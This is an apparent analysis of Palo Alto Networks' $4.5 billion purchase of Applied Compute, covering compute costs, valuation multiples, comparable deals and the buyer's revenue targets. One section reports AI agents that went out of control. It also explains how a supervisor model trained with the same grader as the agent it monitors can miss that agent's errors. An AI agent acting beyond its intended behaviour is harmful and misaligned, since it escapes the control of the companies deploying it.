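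Much of it was probably for computing power, which is expensive to supply. A job advertisement from the autumn of 2025, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said the company trained models on a cluster of several thousand GPUs. If it rented 3,000 of them full-time at $2 an hour each (both figures are illustrative), the bill would be

3,000 × $2 × 24 × 365 ≈ $53 million a year

That is about four times the run rate that Patil posted the following month. The actual cost could be much lower if the company rented the cluster only for short periods or customers paid for some of it directly. SiliconANGLE suggested at the time that these costs might soon lead Applied Compute to raise more money, and the company announced another $80 million less than six months later.

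The most important missing figure is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. On $100 million of revenue, a software company might have $80 million left for research, salaries and profit, while a company that mainly resells computing might have $30 million. Palo Alto Networks' price is about 56 times the first amount and 150 times the second.

Dependence on a few customers is another risk. If a customer accounting for $30 million of the $100 million run rate left, the sale price would be 64 times the remaining run rate instead of 45 times. Several of the named customers build AI products and could eventually train their own models. Long contracts would reduce the risk, but neither the contract lengths nor the largest customers' share of revenue is public.

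### The price in November

Applied Compute's sale price is higher than the November round's valuation, but the size of the increase depends on whether the $3.25 billion was pre-money or post-money:

- If it was post-money, the sale price is 38% higher ($4.5 billion ÷ $3.25 billion).
- If it was pre-money, the company was worth $3.6 billion after the investment, and the sale price is 25% higher ($4.5 billion ÷ $3.6 billion).

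Dina wrote that Palo Alto Networks was paying almost 40% more, which treats the $3.25 billion valuation as post-money. This reading is likelier because Applied Compute gave its April valuation as post-money, and Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round* describes the company as reaching $3.25 billion after it secured the $350 million. But no public statement appears to settle the question, and Open Source For You noted the same uncertainty in August, when the figure under discussion was about $3 billion.

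The two prices were probably set about two and a half months apart, which makes either increase less sudden than the 16 days between the announcements suggest. Forbes reported the investors' terms in early September, and *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush* says Applied Compute had confirmed that it was in talks for $350 million at $3.25 billion. Palo Alto Networks evaluated nine providers before choosing Applied Compute, so the two companies may already have been talking when the round became public.

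Applied Compute's revenue roughly doubled between September, when the investors negotiated their terms, and the announcement of the round. Over that period, the $3.25 billion valuation went from about 65 times the revenue run rate to 32.5 times. Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion, or 45 times the run rate, which is less per dollar of revenue than the investors accepted in September.

A multiple of 45 is high compared with two other deals. Modal, which rents sandboxes to Applied Compute, raised money in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $4.65 billion. That was less than 16 times its annualised revenue, which was more than $300 million (Modal, 2026). Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $3.35 billion for Chronosphere, which makes software for monitoring other software. That was less than 21 times Chronosphere's annual recurring revenue (ARR, revenue from continuing contracts scaled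 up to a year), which was more than $160 million (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

| Deal | Price | Annualised revenue | Price ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Compute's autumn 2025 round | About $500 million | $12.8 million | 39 |
| Applied Compute's latest round, as negotiated | $3.25 billion | About $50 million | 65 |
| Applied Compute's latest round, as announced | $3.25 billion | Over $100 million | At most 32.5 |
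| Sale of Applied Compute | $4.5 billion | Over $100 million | At most 45 |
| Modal's round, May 2026 | $4.65 billion | Over $300 million | At most 15.5 |
| Sale of Chronosphere, November 2025 | $3.35 billion | Over $160 million | At most 21 |

Faster growth, the usual reason for a higher multiple, doesn't explain why Applied Compute's is above Modal's. Modal said it had grown fivefold in the roughly eight months since September. At that pace it would grow about elevenfold in a year, compared with nearly eightfold for Applied Compute. Buyers usually pay a higher multiple for a whole company than investors pay for a small stake, which accounts for some of the gap. Palo Alto Networks also gets a research team that it wants for its own products, and it expects to sell the platform to its existing customers.

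The $4.5 billion price is more than 110 times the company's actual revenue over the past year, estimated at just under $40 million. The buyer also gets the company's cash. If most of the $350 million is still in the bank and the price includes it, Palo Alto Networks is paying about $4.15 billion for the business itself, or 41.5 times the run rate.

At the sale price, the $20 million that early investors put in during June 2025 is worth about $660 million, or 33 times the original investment, if all the valuations are post-money and the company issued no other new shares. On those assumptions, the money bought 20% of the company, and later rounds reduced that stake to about 14.7%. Shares set aside for employees would lower the return. The November investors gain at most 38%, but within a few months.

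### The terms of the sale

The $4.5 billion price is subject to adjustment. Palo Alto Networks is paying in its own shares and expects to close between February and April 2027, so the final value also depends on its share price. If the agreement fixes the number of shares, a 10% fall in the share price before closing would reduce the deal's value to $4.05 billion. If it fixes the dollar amount, the same fall would require Palo Alto Networks to issue about 11% more shares, diluting its existing shareholders. After closing, the sellers remain exposed to the share price for as long as they keep their stock.

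### Why Palo Alto Networks is buying

Arora's argument about security starts with this year's disclosures of AI agents that went out of control. He told analysts that these incidents show how hard it is to foresee everything an agent might do once it has access to a company's software, Alspach reports. He said he can't properly supervise somebody else's application because he doesn't know how it is meant to behave. A team that trains both the application and a second model to watch it would know how the application is meant to behave.

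A supervisor for the furniture shop's agent would work better if it were trained on the refund policy and thousands of correct refunds. But a team that trains both the agent and the supervisor can make the same mistake in both. If the team's grader gives full marks to a letter that offers three possible refunds, and the team uses that grader to train the supervisor too, the supervisor may approve the letter. Companies often have outsiders check important work for this reason. The shop would be safer if different people wrote the supervisor's tests.

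The argument also leaves out closed models. Arora expects every large company to use a mix of open and closed models and says all of them need security. Palo Alto Networks can't train GPT-6 Astra, so it will have to supervise some applications without having trained their models. Its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, already has more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue after five quarters. Those sales suggest that customers will buy security from a company that didn't train their models.

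Arora's other reason is that he wants Palo Alto Networks to get into the "token flow", earning money whenever customers use AI models. He told analysts that open-weight models now carry more than 60% of token traffic, up from less than 5% a year earlier. He also said the new business could become larger than the company's cybersecurity business "if it works".

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, partly support the traffic figures. Open models' share of OpenRouter rose from 34% in January 2026 to 65% in June, according to a Citi analysis cited in The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution* (2026). The June share is close to Arora's current figure, but 34% in January is hard to reconcile with less than 5% two months earlier, so Arora may have used a different measure. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily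 and may be more interested in cheap ones than large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are.

A share of tokens also overstates a share of spending, because open models are cheaper. Suppose they carry 60% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, which is the saving that Patil claims for Applied Compute's models. Their share of spending is then

60 × 1 ÷ (60 × 1 + 40 × 10) ≈ 13%

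The Star cites a JP Morgan estimate that some Chinese models cost a fiftieth as much per token as American ones. At that price, open models with 60% of token use would receive only about 3% of spending. The market for serving them is therefore much smaller than their share of tokens suggests, though training and support also bring in money.

### What the buyer expects

Palo Alto Networks expects Applied Compute to contribute more than $1 billion in ARR by fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2029. To reach $1 billion from $100 million in November 2026, revenue would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year. That is far slower than last year's growth, but the business will be much larger. If the price per token halves each year and customers keep buying the same mix of services, the company will need to serve about 4.6 times as many tokens each year as the year before to reach that figure.

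Revenue of $1 billion might be enough to justify the price. If Palo Alto Networks wants a return of 20% a year (an illustrative rate), the business would have to be worth about $7.3 billion by July 2029. That is 7.3 times revenue of $1 billion, a much lower multiple than any in the table. If revenue reached only $500 million, the multiple would have to be 14.6, close to the multiple investors paid for Modal in 2026. Low margins would make either multiple harder to defend. These calculations leave out any benefit to Palo Alto Networks' security products.

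The target also requires a different customer base. Applied Compute would need about 110 customers paying about $9 million a year, the rough average for its named customers, or about 5,900 paying $170,000, the average for Prisma AIRS. Palo Alto Networks has the sales staff to reach thousands of companies, but most of them probably don't employ anyone who trains models. They would need the embedded arrangement, which a team of a few dozen can't provide to that many companies.
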